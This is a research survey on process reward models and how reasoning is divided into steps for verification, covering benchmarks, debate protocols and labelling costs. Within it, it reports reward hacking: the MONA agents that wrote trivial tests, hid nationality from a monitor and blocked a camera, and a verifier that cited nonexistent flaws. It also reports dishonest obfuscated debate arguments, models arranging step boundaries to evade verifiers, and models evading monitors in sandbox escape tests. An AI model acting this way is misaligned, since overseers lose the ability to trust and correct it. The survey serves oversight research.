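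Contradictions are harder to attribute to one step. Suppose a solution estimates a clinic's yearly costs without knowing its opening days. Step 2 assumes that the clinic opens five days a week, and step 9 multiplies a daily cost by seven to get a weekly one. Either assumption is reasonable alone, but they can't both hold. A verifier that checks step 9 against only its premises will miss the conflict, because step 2 isn't one of them. Comparing every pair of steps would expose it, but $n$ steps form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for 10 steps and 11,175 for 150.

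Circular reasoning also spans several steps. A proof may assume its conclusion early on, in different words, and derive it later by valid inferences.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su et al., 2025) measured how well PRMs detect these faults. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions so that each contained a particular kind of error. The scores below, out of 100, combine performance on right and wrong steps. The weakest PRMs scored about 50 across all categories.

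| Inserted fault | Average of 14 PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 61.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Circular argument | 52.9 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |

Contradictions were only slightly harder for PRMs to catch than plain false statements, but missing conditions and circular arguments were much harder. People caught every kind about equally well. The models date from early 2025 and the errors were artificial, so the gaps between rows are more informative than the scores.

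### Correct steps towards the wrong end

A solution can also prove the wrong thing. Asked to show that n is even whenever n² is even, a student writes n = 2k, gets n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), and concludes that n² is even. Every line is correct, but the student has proved the converse. Dividing the proof into smaller steps will not reveal this, because the fault is a mismatch between the last line and the question. Formal proofs have the same weakness if someone formalises the wrong statement.

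A poor plan is a different fault, because each step may be correct and relevant. To find the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰⁰, a solver could multiply by 7 repeatedly, writing out each product in full. Each multiplication so far may be right, but the solver will probably run out of time or make a mistake before finishing. The last digits of powers of 7 repeat in a cycle of four, so a solver who looks for a pattern can quickly see that the answer is 1.

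A verifier that scores correctness should accept every multiplication, but one that scores value can detect the bad plan, because few rollouts from this beginning will reach the answer. However, value scores depend on the completing model as well as the plan. A strong model may abandon the bad plan and still reach the answer, which raises the plan's score.

### When a later step repairs an earlier one

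The opposite problem arises when a solution contains a wrong step but is sound by the end. Suppose a model writes 13 × 7 = 81, adds 5 to get 86, then corrects the product to 91 and the total to 96. A benchmark for locating the first error would mark this solution as faulty at its first step, though someone who only needs a reliable answer would accept it.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training data for PRMs doesn't prepare them for how often reasoning models correct themselves. Developers commonly keep a faulty solution only up to its first error, so the PRM isn't trained on the corrections that follow. The researchers tested three PRMs on solutions with correct answers, some error-free and others containing errors corrected in later steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones. For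 Skywork-PRM-7B the figures were 93% and 59%, and for MathShepherd-PRM-7B they were 79% and 27%.

Rollouts are also a problem here because a step's label depends on what the completing model does afterwards. If that model tends to fix a mistake, the mistaken step gets a good label. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions using rollouts from two different models, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

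Their alternative is to have a language model label every step under two rules. The first, error propagation, marks a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. The second, error cessation, marks a step as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. In the multiplication example, 81 + 5 = 86 is therefore wrong, and everything from the correction onwards is right. Under the convention used in the algebra example, 81 + 5 = 86 would pass. *Hard2Verify* also marks steps that build on a mistake as wrong. Because benchmarks follow different conventions, their error counts may differ even when the annotators agree about the mathematics.

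A PRM trained on these labels reached an F1 of 0.83 on classifying individual steps, against 0.77 for the best of the others. This test favours the new PRM because the test labels follow the same rules as its training data. Choosing among 64 sampled answers is a fairer test, since it depends only on final answers. On that test, the new PRM scored 81.6% on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, and the runner-up 77.8%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it tied with MathShepherd at 26.7%.

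A second approach changes the size of the training examples. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, train a Hierarchical Reward Model (HRM) on single steps and on every pair of neighbouring steps merged into one:

$$D_{\text{HRM}} = D_{\text{PRM}} \cup \{(s_i + s_{i+1},\ R(s_i + s_{i+1})) : 1 \le i < N\}$$

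Here $D$ is the training data, $R$ is the label and $N$ is the number of steps. A merged pair can receive credit when its second step corrects the first. The exact position of a boundary also matters less because the pairs overlap, so most boundaries fall inside one of them.

The researchers used each reward model to guide a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct. The PRM and the HRM chose the best of several candidates for each successive step, while an outcome reward model chose among complete solutions. With human labels for training, accuracy was:

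| Candidates | Outcome reward model | PRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.2% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 61.1% | 74.4% |
| 24 | 63.3% | 57.7% | 80.0% |

With more candidates to choose from, the PRM's choices got worse while the HRM's improved. The PRM's decline suggests that the search was finding steps that the PRM overrated. The test set apparently had only about 90 problems, since all the published accuracies are multiples of 1/90, but the 22-point gap at 24 candidates is too large to put down to chance. The HRM's lead shrank with automatically generated labels. For the same 72-billion-parameter model choosing among 512 candidates, accuracy was 72.2% with the HRM and 70.0% with the PRM, a difference of about two problems.

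After training, the HRM still scores one step at a time. Training on merged examples may help it recognise a repair, but it doesn't let the model compare step 2 with step 9 or detect a missing case in a proof.

### Graders that read the whole proof

A grader who reads a whole proof can check whether its cases cover every possibility and whether its conclusion answers the question. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to grade proofs in this way. The model gives a score of 1 to a complete and rigorous proof and 0.5 to a generally correct one with minor errors or omitted details. A proof gets 0 if it has fatal errors or severe omissions, or if it doesn't address the problem.

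Training the verifier on one score per proof left a loophole. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ was an expert's score and $s'$ its own, so it could earn full reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while citing a flaw that wasn't there. The team closed this loophole with a meta-verifier, a second grader that checks whether the cited flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the written analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. Accurate written analyses recover some of the information about where a proof fails that a single score leaves out.

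A single reading of a whole proof still misses a lot. For the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues ran 64 separate analyses of each candidate proof and kept refining the proofs until one passed all 64 or the search reached its limit. Huang, Tang and colleagues instead vary how much of the proof each check focuses on in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2025). Their method checks the whole proof, then directs the verifier to each half, then to each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error.

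On 1,000 expert-graded olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini passed 92% of correct proofs when it read each proof once, and it caught about 66% of faulty ones, a figure calculated from the published F1. With up to seven checks at three sizes, it caught 82% of faulty proofs and passed 85% of correct ones. Some of that 7-point drop in correct proofs passed reflects mistakes in the benchmark. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the experts had marked correct. Nine contained critical errors the experts had missed, nine had minor errors, and only two of the rejections were baseless. For the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were baseless.

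Strict step-by-step judgement can also give good verdicts on whole proofs. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 labelled every step, and Pandit and colleagues rejected a solution if any step failed. These verdicts had an F1 of 89.5%, calculated as for ProcessBench. When the researchers asked GPT-5 directly for the first wrong step, its F1 was 69.7%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 64.9% on whole-solution verdicts and 37.3% on finding the first wrong step.

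None of these studies reports separate results for omissions, contradictions and local slips. The argument for grading whole proofs to catch omissions is therefore based more on how the graders work than on measured gains. The evidence is better for using several step sizes together than for using any one size.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Some false arguments defeat step-level checking even when everyone knows a flaw exists. In AI debate, a proposed method of oversight, two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. They break a complicated claim into smaller ones until they reach a point the judge can settle. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions under similar rules. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither side could say where.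 Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose N is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that N isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a practical amount of time. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors up to √N into ten ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, so they have to pick a range at random. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten more. After three rounds there are 1,000 possible ranges, and the honest debater's random picks lead to the one containing a factor in one debate out of 1,000, on average.

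The same trick works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and finding out which requires determining whether A is true. Repeating the trick on each assertion divides the argument into finer steps, so a randomly chosen step is more likely to be true and looks less suspicious, even though the conclusion is still false. An honest argument can look the same, with many steps that neither debater can fully check, so the judge can't simply reject long arguments.

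Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, labels its probability too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. A human judges the small claim left at the end. The opening round rewards the prover for agreeing with the estimator's first estimate. After that, the prover is rewarded only for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

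In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 1 in 10 chance of containing a factor. The prover can't do better without factoring N. It will probably pick a range with no factor, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, and the error shrinks to 0.01 in the next round. The prover gains very little, even though the estimator never finds the false assertion.

This defence creates a risk for honest provers, because an estimator could also cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims and $M(z)$ the conclusion that follows from them. Now replace $z$ with random answers $z'$, each of which is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$ and every such $z'$,

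$$P[M(z') \ne M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that slight doubts about the parts cast only slight doubt on the whole. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are. A proof in which all $q$ subclaims are necessary has $\rho = q$, because a single error in a random place always breaks the proof, but each subclaim has only a $1/q$ chance of being the wrong one. Ordinary step-by-step mathematics is therefore among the least stable kinds of argument. The paper suggests that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and reserve this kind of debate for less exact ones.

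The main theorem has two parts. For a debate with $d$ levels of subdivision, an honest prover with a stable argument and correct answers to all its subclaims can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the average reward to at most

$$\frac{P[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

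where $\eta$ is a small error that more computation can reduce. The second part doesn't require stability, so the protocol's failures are on the cautious side. It rejects a true claim if the prover can find only unstable arguments for it. Whether a better protocol could accept such claims is an open question.

The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. The estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, which limits the protocol to a few at a time. The honest prover's guaranteed reward can be tiny, such as 1/4,096 when $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so training would have to find one by other means. The paper reports no experiments. In the original version, defining stability with conditional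 probabilities caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### Strategies spread over several actions

Individually acceptable steps can also add up to a harmful strategy when a model acts in the world. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. An agent follows an undesired strategy and collects a high total reward. At least two of its steps were each necessary for that reward, but not sufficient alone. A step here is an action, such as one turn of dialogue, that ends with a reward or a response from the environment.

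Rewarding each step separately doesn't prevent this, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of present and future rewards. An action can pay off by making a later reward easier to get, even if the overseer doesn't see the connection. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts that link. For a state $s_i$ and an action $a_i$, the two objectives are:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max\ \big[r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)\big]$$

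The discount $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA uses only the immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval reward $r^A$, which is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan, but only through actions whose usefulness the overseer can foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two objectives in three small environments, giving both the same rewards at each step. The first two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. The third was a simple grid game with more steps.

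| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them and did badly on hidden tests | Earned less reward in training but did better on the hidden tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid nationality in the tone of the summary and used it to decide | Made decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
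| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera with a box, then pushed two boxes in | Pushed one box in |

In the loan task, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time, so an agent could score higher by using nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, which the monitor did not penalise. Changing only the nationality in the application greatly reduced that agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's.

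The approval must come from foresight, not from observed results. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on rollouts, in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and the outcome determined the first step's reward. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. Developers often train PRMs on rollouts, so these PRMs could reward an early step for setting up a later hack.

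MONA also lowers performance. Its agents earn less measured reward almost by definition, and they won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. In the loan task, the MONA agent scored about as high as possible without using nationality, but still lower than the agent that cheated. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and fix. They intended it for agents whose strategies people can't evaluate.

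MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside one step. For example, in the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. These two limits may require very short steps for a very capable agent. Extending the training horizon to cover several steps has the same effect as making the steps longer. In the grid game, longer horizons generally improved performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera.

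## Should a rule, a measure of uncertainty or the model itself set the boundaries?

After choosing a step size, developers still have to decide where each step ends. Cutting the student's algebra into three equal-length pieces would split the faulty expansion between two of them, while cutting at line breaks would keep it whole. Developers can apply a fixed rule to the text, cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token was high, or have the model mark its own steps.

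### Fixed rules

A rule such as "start a new step at every blank line" gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute. But in the complex-number passage from Xiong and colleagues, blank lines separated a sentence from the equation it introduced.

The same passage also shows an advantage of small steps. One line simplifies x + yi − i + 2 to (x + 2) + yi, which loses the −i. A later line gives the magnitude of a fraction using a formula with no division. Splitting at blank lines puts these two mistakes in separate steps, while keeping the passage together, as Xiong and colleagues recommend, gives both a single verdict.

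Fragmentation gets worse in long reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that, for most open models that reason at length before answering, splitting at blank lines produces more than 150 steps per solution, with only about 30 tokens in each.

Few studies compare several rules on the same task. *Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for a method that averages a model's confidence over each step. If the average falls well below its recent level, the method inserts the word "wait" to prompt the model to reconsider. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered every question 64 times under each of seven settings. The mathematics column below averages the published scores for four competitions.

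| Where steps end | Science questions | Mathematics | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 62.7% | 74.2% | 67.1% |
| Single line breaks | 61.4% | 73.4% | 66.0% |
| Uncertain tokens | 57.4% | 72.4% | 63.1% |
| Every 256 tokens | 56.7% | 73.3% | 63.0% |
| Every 512 tokens | 56.3% | 73.3% | 62.7% |
| Every 1,024 tokens | 60.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| Every 2,048 tokens | 57.1% | 72.0% | 62.7% |

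Splitting at blank lines scored highest in every column, but most of its lead comes from the science questions. On mathematics, the best and worst settings differ by only about two points. The scores also don't change smoothly with the number of tokens, so some of the differences are probably noise. The uncertain-token setting didn't test uncertainty alone, because Yang and colleagues had to impose a minimum of 200 tokens per step to avoid very short steps.

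The experiment measured how often the final answer was right. Its results support pausing at blank lines to check a model's confidence, but they don't show whether a verifier finds more errors in steps divided that way.

### Cutting where the model was unsure

A solution is most likely to branch where the model had a real choice about what to write next. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, use this idea to place boundaries without looking at the layout. Their confidence measure is the probability that the model gave to the token it actually wrote. For the token $s_i$ in an answer to question $q$, that is

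$$c_i = p(s_i \mid q, s_{<i})$$

The procedure has three stages:

1. The model writes 30 solutions to each training problem, and the software records $c_i$ for every token.
2. The software sets a threshold $\tau$ so that 2% of all tokens fall below it.
3. A step ends at each token with $c_i < \tau$.

At 2%, steps average about 50 tokens. Liu and colleagues chose 2% because they cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as putting the share of human thinking that is deep at that level. Their choice therefore rests on an analogy between people and language models.

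To label these steps for training a process reward model (PRM), eight rollouts are sampled from the end of each step, and the step is labelled good if any rollout reaches the right answer. The trained PRM can then guide a model as it generates text. Whenever the model's most likely next token has a probability below the threshold $\tau$, the PRM scores the leading candidates and the best one is used.

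In the algebra example, a model that has written "3x −" might split its probability between 6 and 2 and then write 2. If the probability of the 2 is below $\tau$, the step ends after it. Almost every rollout from there will fail, so the label marks the exact numeral where the solution went wrong. However, the next step begins with "= 2x + 5", which is half an equation. Rollouts can start anywhere, but a person or model judging whether a step is correct needs a complete claim.

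In the mathematics data from a Mistral model, formulas made up 4% of the tokens but contained 21% of the cuts between steps. Another 29% of the cuts fell on conjunctions, where the model may only have been choosing between two ways of saying the same thing. Fewer than 3% fell on line breaks.

The boundaries also depend on which model wrote the text. In data from a Llama model, 15% of boundaries fell on punctuation, compared with 5% for Mistral.

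In the guided-writing tests, the AdaptiveStep PRM improved accuracy on both mathematics and code. For each mathematics test, the comparison figure comes from whichever of two earlier PRMs did better.

| Test | No guidance | AdaptiveStep PRM | Better rival PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.1% | 79.5% | 75.7% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 25.0% | 28.6% | 27.8% |
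| Programming (LeetCode) | 26.3% | 28.0% | – |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 19.2% | 19.9% | – |

The 14.4% improvement that Liu and colleagues report on MATH500 is relative to the unguided score; the absolute gain is 3.6 percentage points. The LeetCode test has 175 problems, so the gain there is three more problems solved.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the boundaries. The rival PRMs differed in their training problems and number of rollouts, and the AdaptiveStep PRM in the table was built on a Llama model. A version built on Mistral scored 26.8% on MATH500, below both rivals. For code, the only rival was an outcome reward model used to choose among complete programs, so the experiment compared process rewards with outcome rewards.

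Liu and colleagues tested placement more directly by varying where a trained PRM gave its scores when choosing among 64 answers. One AdaptiveStep PRM reached 90.5% when it scored at low-confidence tokens and 90.2% when it scored at five random positions. The other reached 85.8% at low-confidence tokens and 87.0% at random positions. Two PRMs trained by other teams lost one point or less when their scoring moved from line breaks to random positions. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that their PRMs generalise to new positions. The results also suggest that exact placement hardly matters when a PRM only has to choose among finished answers.

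Placement matters more for locating errors, and boundaries based on uncertainty don't isolate the errors a model makes confidently. If a model has firmly learned the wrong rule for expanding brackets, it will write the 2 with high confidence, so no boundary will fall there and the error will be somewhere inside a longer step. Confident, repeated mistakes are among the most important for an overseer to find.

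### Training the model to mark its own steps

Xiong and colleagues' method, StepWiser, starts from a written definition of a good step. Each step should serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing a self-contained calculation, and should follow one continuous line of logic. A new step should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as when it moves from solving for a variable to verifying the answer.

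To teach a model these rules, the researchers sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems and kept up to four correct ones per problem. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then divided each solution into steps eight separate times. The researchers discarded any division that changed the original text and fine-tuned the smaller model on the rest. The fine-tuned model marked its steps as it wrote. All of the examples were correct solutions, so none showed where boundaries belong in a muddled or mistaken one.

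| Model | Boundaries | Steps per solution | Tokens per solution | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Blank lines | 9.6 | 687 | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Model's own marks | 6.0 | 714 | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Blank lines | 9.9 | 733 | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Model's own marks | 6.8 | 768 | 73.3% |

The average step grew from just over 70 tokens to about 115, and accuracy barely changed. He and Li found the same with instructions alone. Telling Qwen3-1.7B to use numbered headings left its average accuracy on eight benchmarks almost unchanged, at 43.8% compared with 43.4%.

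Fewer steps also meant less labelling. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts from each step, which took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors for the 7-billion-parameter model. At the same time per step, labelling steps split at blank lines would have taken about 20 days.

The boundaries can change the labels as well as their number. One of the labelling rules compares the success rate of rollouts after a step, $\hat{Q}_i$, with the rate before it, and marks the step as good if

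$$\frac{\hat{Q}_i}{\hat{Q}_{i-1}} > \gamma$$

For the larger model, the threshold $\gamma$ was 0.7. If 10 of 16 rollouts succeed at first, 8 after one step and 6 after the next, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.75, so both steps are labeled good. If the same text forms a single step, the ratio is 0.6 and the step is labeled bad. A solution can therefore deteriorate gradually without any of its small steps getting a bad label.

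The researchers used these labels to train a judge that writes an analysis of each step before giving its verdict. They trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 whenever the verdict matched the label. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first error, the best 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9. A classifier trained on the same kind of labels, without written analysis or reinforcement learning, scored 39.7.

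Much of that gain comes from factors other than segmentation. Removing the written analysis from one version of the larger judge lowered its score from 60.5 to 47.9. Training on unequal numbers of good and bad steps also lowered the score. All of these judges learned from steps that the model had marked itself.

An appendix tests segmentation separately. Its scores for self-marked steps match those of the 1.5-billion-parameter judge:

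| Label and training method | Blank lines | Model's own marks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rollout succeeds, classifier | 27.5 | 27.2 | −0.3 |
| Ratio of success rates, classifier | 23.9 | 24.1 | +0.2 |
| Any rollout succeeds, written judgements and reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 | +3.7 |
| Ratio of success rates, written judgements and reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 | +5.2 |

Better boundaries made almost no difference to the classifiers. Written judgements and reinforcement learning raised the score by 7.1 points when steps were split at blank lines and given ratio labels, and letting the model mark its own steps added another 5.2. Segmentation therefore accounts for about two fifths of the total improvement, but only in combination with the other changes. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to uninformative steps in the training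 data.

The benefit was greatest on hard problems. With ratio labels, the judge's score rose from 17.3 to 26.3 on one olympiad set but only from 46.3 to 46.9 on grade-school problems.

ProcessBench used a language model to divide its solutions into logically complete steps, so the test favours a judge trained on similar steps. The ablation also covers only the smaller model, so it doesn't show how much segmentation contributed to the larger judge's 61.9.

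When a model marks its own steps, a judge can check each one as soon as the model finishes it. Xiong and colleagues did this and had the model rewrite rejected steps up to five times. Average accuracy on two test sets rose from 57.4% to 63.3% for the larger model. That model discarded about 295 tokens for every 653 it kept. Step size matters because rejecting a step discards all of it, including any sound work.

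### Training on more than one division

A PRM can learn from more than one set of boundaries. In *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) train first on merged steps and then on the original ones. Their method, CFPRM, groups neighbouring steps into non-overlapping windows of size $C$ and gives each merged step the label of its last original step. It then reduces $C$ until every step stands alone. This is meant to reduce the influence of steps that repeat earlier reasoning without having to detect them.

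The labelling rule can hide errors. In one of the paper's examples, steps 4 and 7 of a seven-step solution are wrong. With $C = 3$, steps 4 to 6 become a single step, which counts as right because step 6 is right. That label makes sense if step 5 or 6 repairs the mistake in step 4, but otherwise it misleads the PRM.

Merging pairs of steps raised average accuracy in all 12 main comparisons, which covered two base models, three training objectives and two test sets. The PRMs chose among 8 to 64 sampled answers. Eleven of the gains were between 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points, and the twelfth was 3.4. The merged steps also gave the PRMs extra training on the same solutions, which may explain part of the improvement.

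Larger windows were less reliable. With $C = 4$, one training objective showed no gain on one test set and fell below its unmerged baseline on the other. A trained CFPRM model still scores individual steps, so the method makes training less dependent on one way of dividing the reasoning but doesn't change the boundaries used for checking.

### When clear boundaries are not enough

The failed trials in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* show that even very clear steps may not produce a useful reward. In one of the two tasks, a model had to work out the price of a restaurant dish from statements comparing the prices of other dishes, or answer "Unknown" if the statements were insufficient. It was instructed to put each step inside tags, derive one new price per step, and state the dish and its price.

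Few written steps are easier to check than these, because a program could compare each value with the true price. The researchers tried rewards based on such matches, on verdicts from a language model and on measures of uncertainty. None of these rewards worked, and they note that even plausible rewards differed substantially between algebra and logic.

Outcome rewards also failed on the price task, leaving all three models answering "Unknown" to every question. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to 99.3%. The models had probably been producing too few correct attempts to learn from, a problem that moving the boundaries wouldn't solve.

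### Who controls the inspection points?

All three approaches give the model under oversight some control over where its steps begin and end. It writes the blank lines that a rule splits on, its probabilities determine the uncertain points, and it inserts the tags when it sets the boundaries itself. This matters little if the verdicts on its steps aren't used to reward it. Once they are, training may favour boundaries that make bad reasoning harder to catch.

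A model that sets its own step boundaries could hide a doubtful inference in a long step of routine algebra. It could also put a claim in one step and its weak justification in the next, so that neither looks clearly wrong. If the reward depends on the number of steps, the model could increase its reward by dividing the same reasoning into more or fewer steps.

The StepWiser experiments put little of this pressure on the model, which learned where to put boundaries by imitating Llama's divisions before the judge existed. The closest test was when Xiong and colleagues used the judge to select training data. Among solutions with right answers, they kept those with the highest average score per step and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when they selected by outcome alone. That average depends on the boundaries, but one round of selection gives a model little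 opportunity to exploit them, so long reinforcement learning against the judge would be a harder test.

An overseer can regain some control by dividing the text after the model has finished. A separate model can divide it by meaning, although it may place the boundaries differently on each run. The overseer can also inspect random points, which the model can't predict and so can't arrange its text around. This looks feasible for PRMs that score everything written so far, because Liu and colleagues found that such PRMs lost little accuracy with random positions. A verifier that judges separate claims would need each random point moved to the end of a sentence.

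### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Every segmentation method divides the written text, which may leave out most of the model's reasoning. A capable model asked for the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰⁰ might find the answer internally and write only "The last digit is 1." No choice of boundary reveals the missing calculation, so the verifier must either solve the problem itself or accept the answer without checking it.

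This limit is becoming more important. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing improves closely in line with pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text. If that continues, unwritten reasoning will grow as models become more capable, whether or not developers intend it.

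Uncertainty-based boundaries are especially likely to miss reasoning that the model doesn't write out. A model that has already worked out a result internally tends to write it with high confidence, so the method won't place a boundary there, even if the result took a lot of reasoning.

The Institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. When it told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that was shown only their actions.

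A strict verifier can recover some of the missing reasoning by rejecting any step that lacks support, even if the step's conclusion is true. Training against such a verifier encourages a model to write out more of its argument. The added steps may show that the conclusion is sound, but the model could have reached it through different reasoning.

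## What do finer steps cost to label and check?

A process reward model (PRM) learns from steps that a person or program has judged, so each extra step needs another label. Extra steps can also require more checks when the PRM guides a model as it writes.

### From labelling by hand to auditing

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Its annotators gave about 800,000 labels to steps in model-written solutions to some 12,000 competition problems, an average of 67 labels per problem. They rated each step good, neutral or bad and stopped at the first error, which saved work and meant they didn't have to decide how to judge steps that build on a mistake. When choosing what to label, the researchers favoured solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers, because training a PRM to catch these matters most.

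Labels for problems that challenge recent models take experts far longer. Pandit and colleagues report spending more than 500 hours on the 1,860 step labels in *Hard2Verify*, or about 16 minutes per step and 2.5 hours per solution. Most of the annotators had advanced training in mathematics. They worked from official solutions, and every label went through three rounds of review. At that rate, labeling a collection the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours, or more than 100 years of full-time work for one person. Splitting the same proofs into twice as many steps probably wouldn't double the hours, because an expert has to understand the whole argument either way. But each extra label would still need a decision and three reviews.

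Even labels made with this much care contain mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) changed the verdict on five *Hard2Verify* solutions from valid to invalid, about one in eight of the solutions whose steps the annotators had all passed. Four contained a false step, such as an upper bound used as if it were an equality. The fifth omitted one direction of the proof, which takes a full page in the official solution.

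Newer projects use experts more sparingly. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), annotators see a language model's guess at the first wrong step before they judge a proof, with instructions not to trust it by default. They record problems only up to the first fatal error. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, has a language model label every step and uses people only to audit a sample of 50 solutions, where they agreed with 84% of the step labels. In a second audit, by a frontier model, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added anything useful. Reasoning steps made up just a tenth of that audit, so the 0.12 figure is imprecise, but the model's labels seem least dependable for the kind of step that matters most in process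 oversight.

### Labels from rollouts

Rollouts replace the annotator with an answer key. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, have a language model complete a solution several times from the end of each step, then compare the final answers with the correct one. If $N$ rollouts from step $i$ give answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the step can get either of two labels:

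$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

The hard label estimates whether a solution can still succeed from a given step, and the soft label estimates how likely it is to succeed. With eight rollouts per step, the method labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotation.

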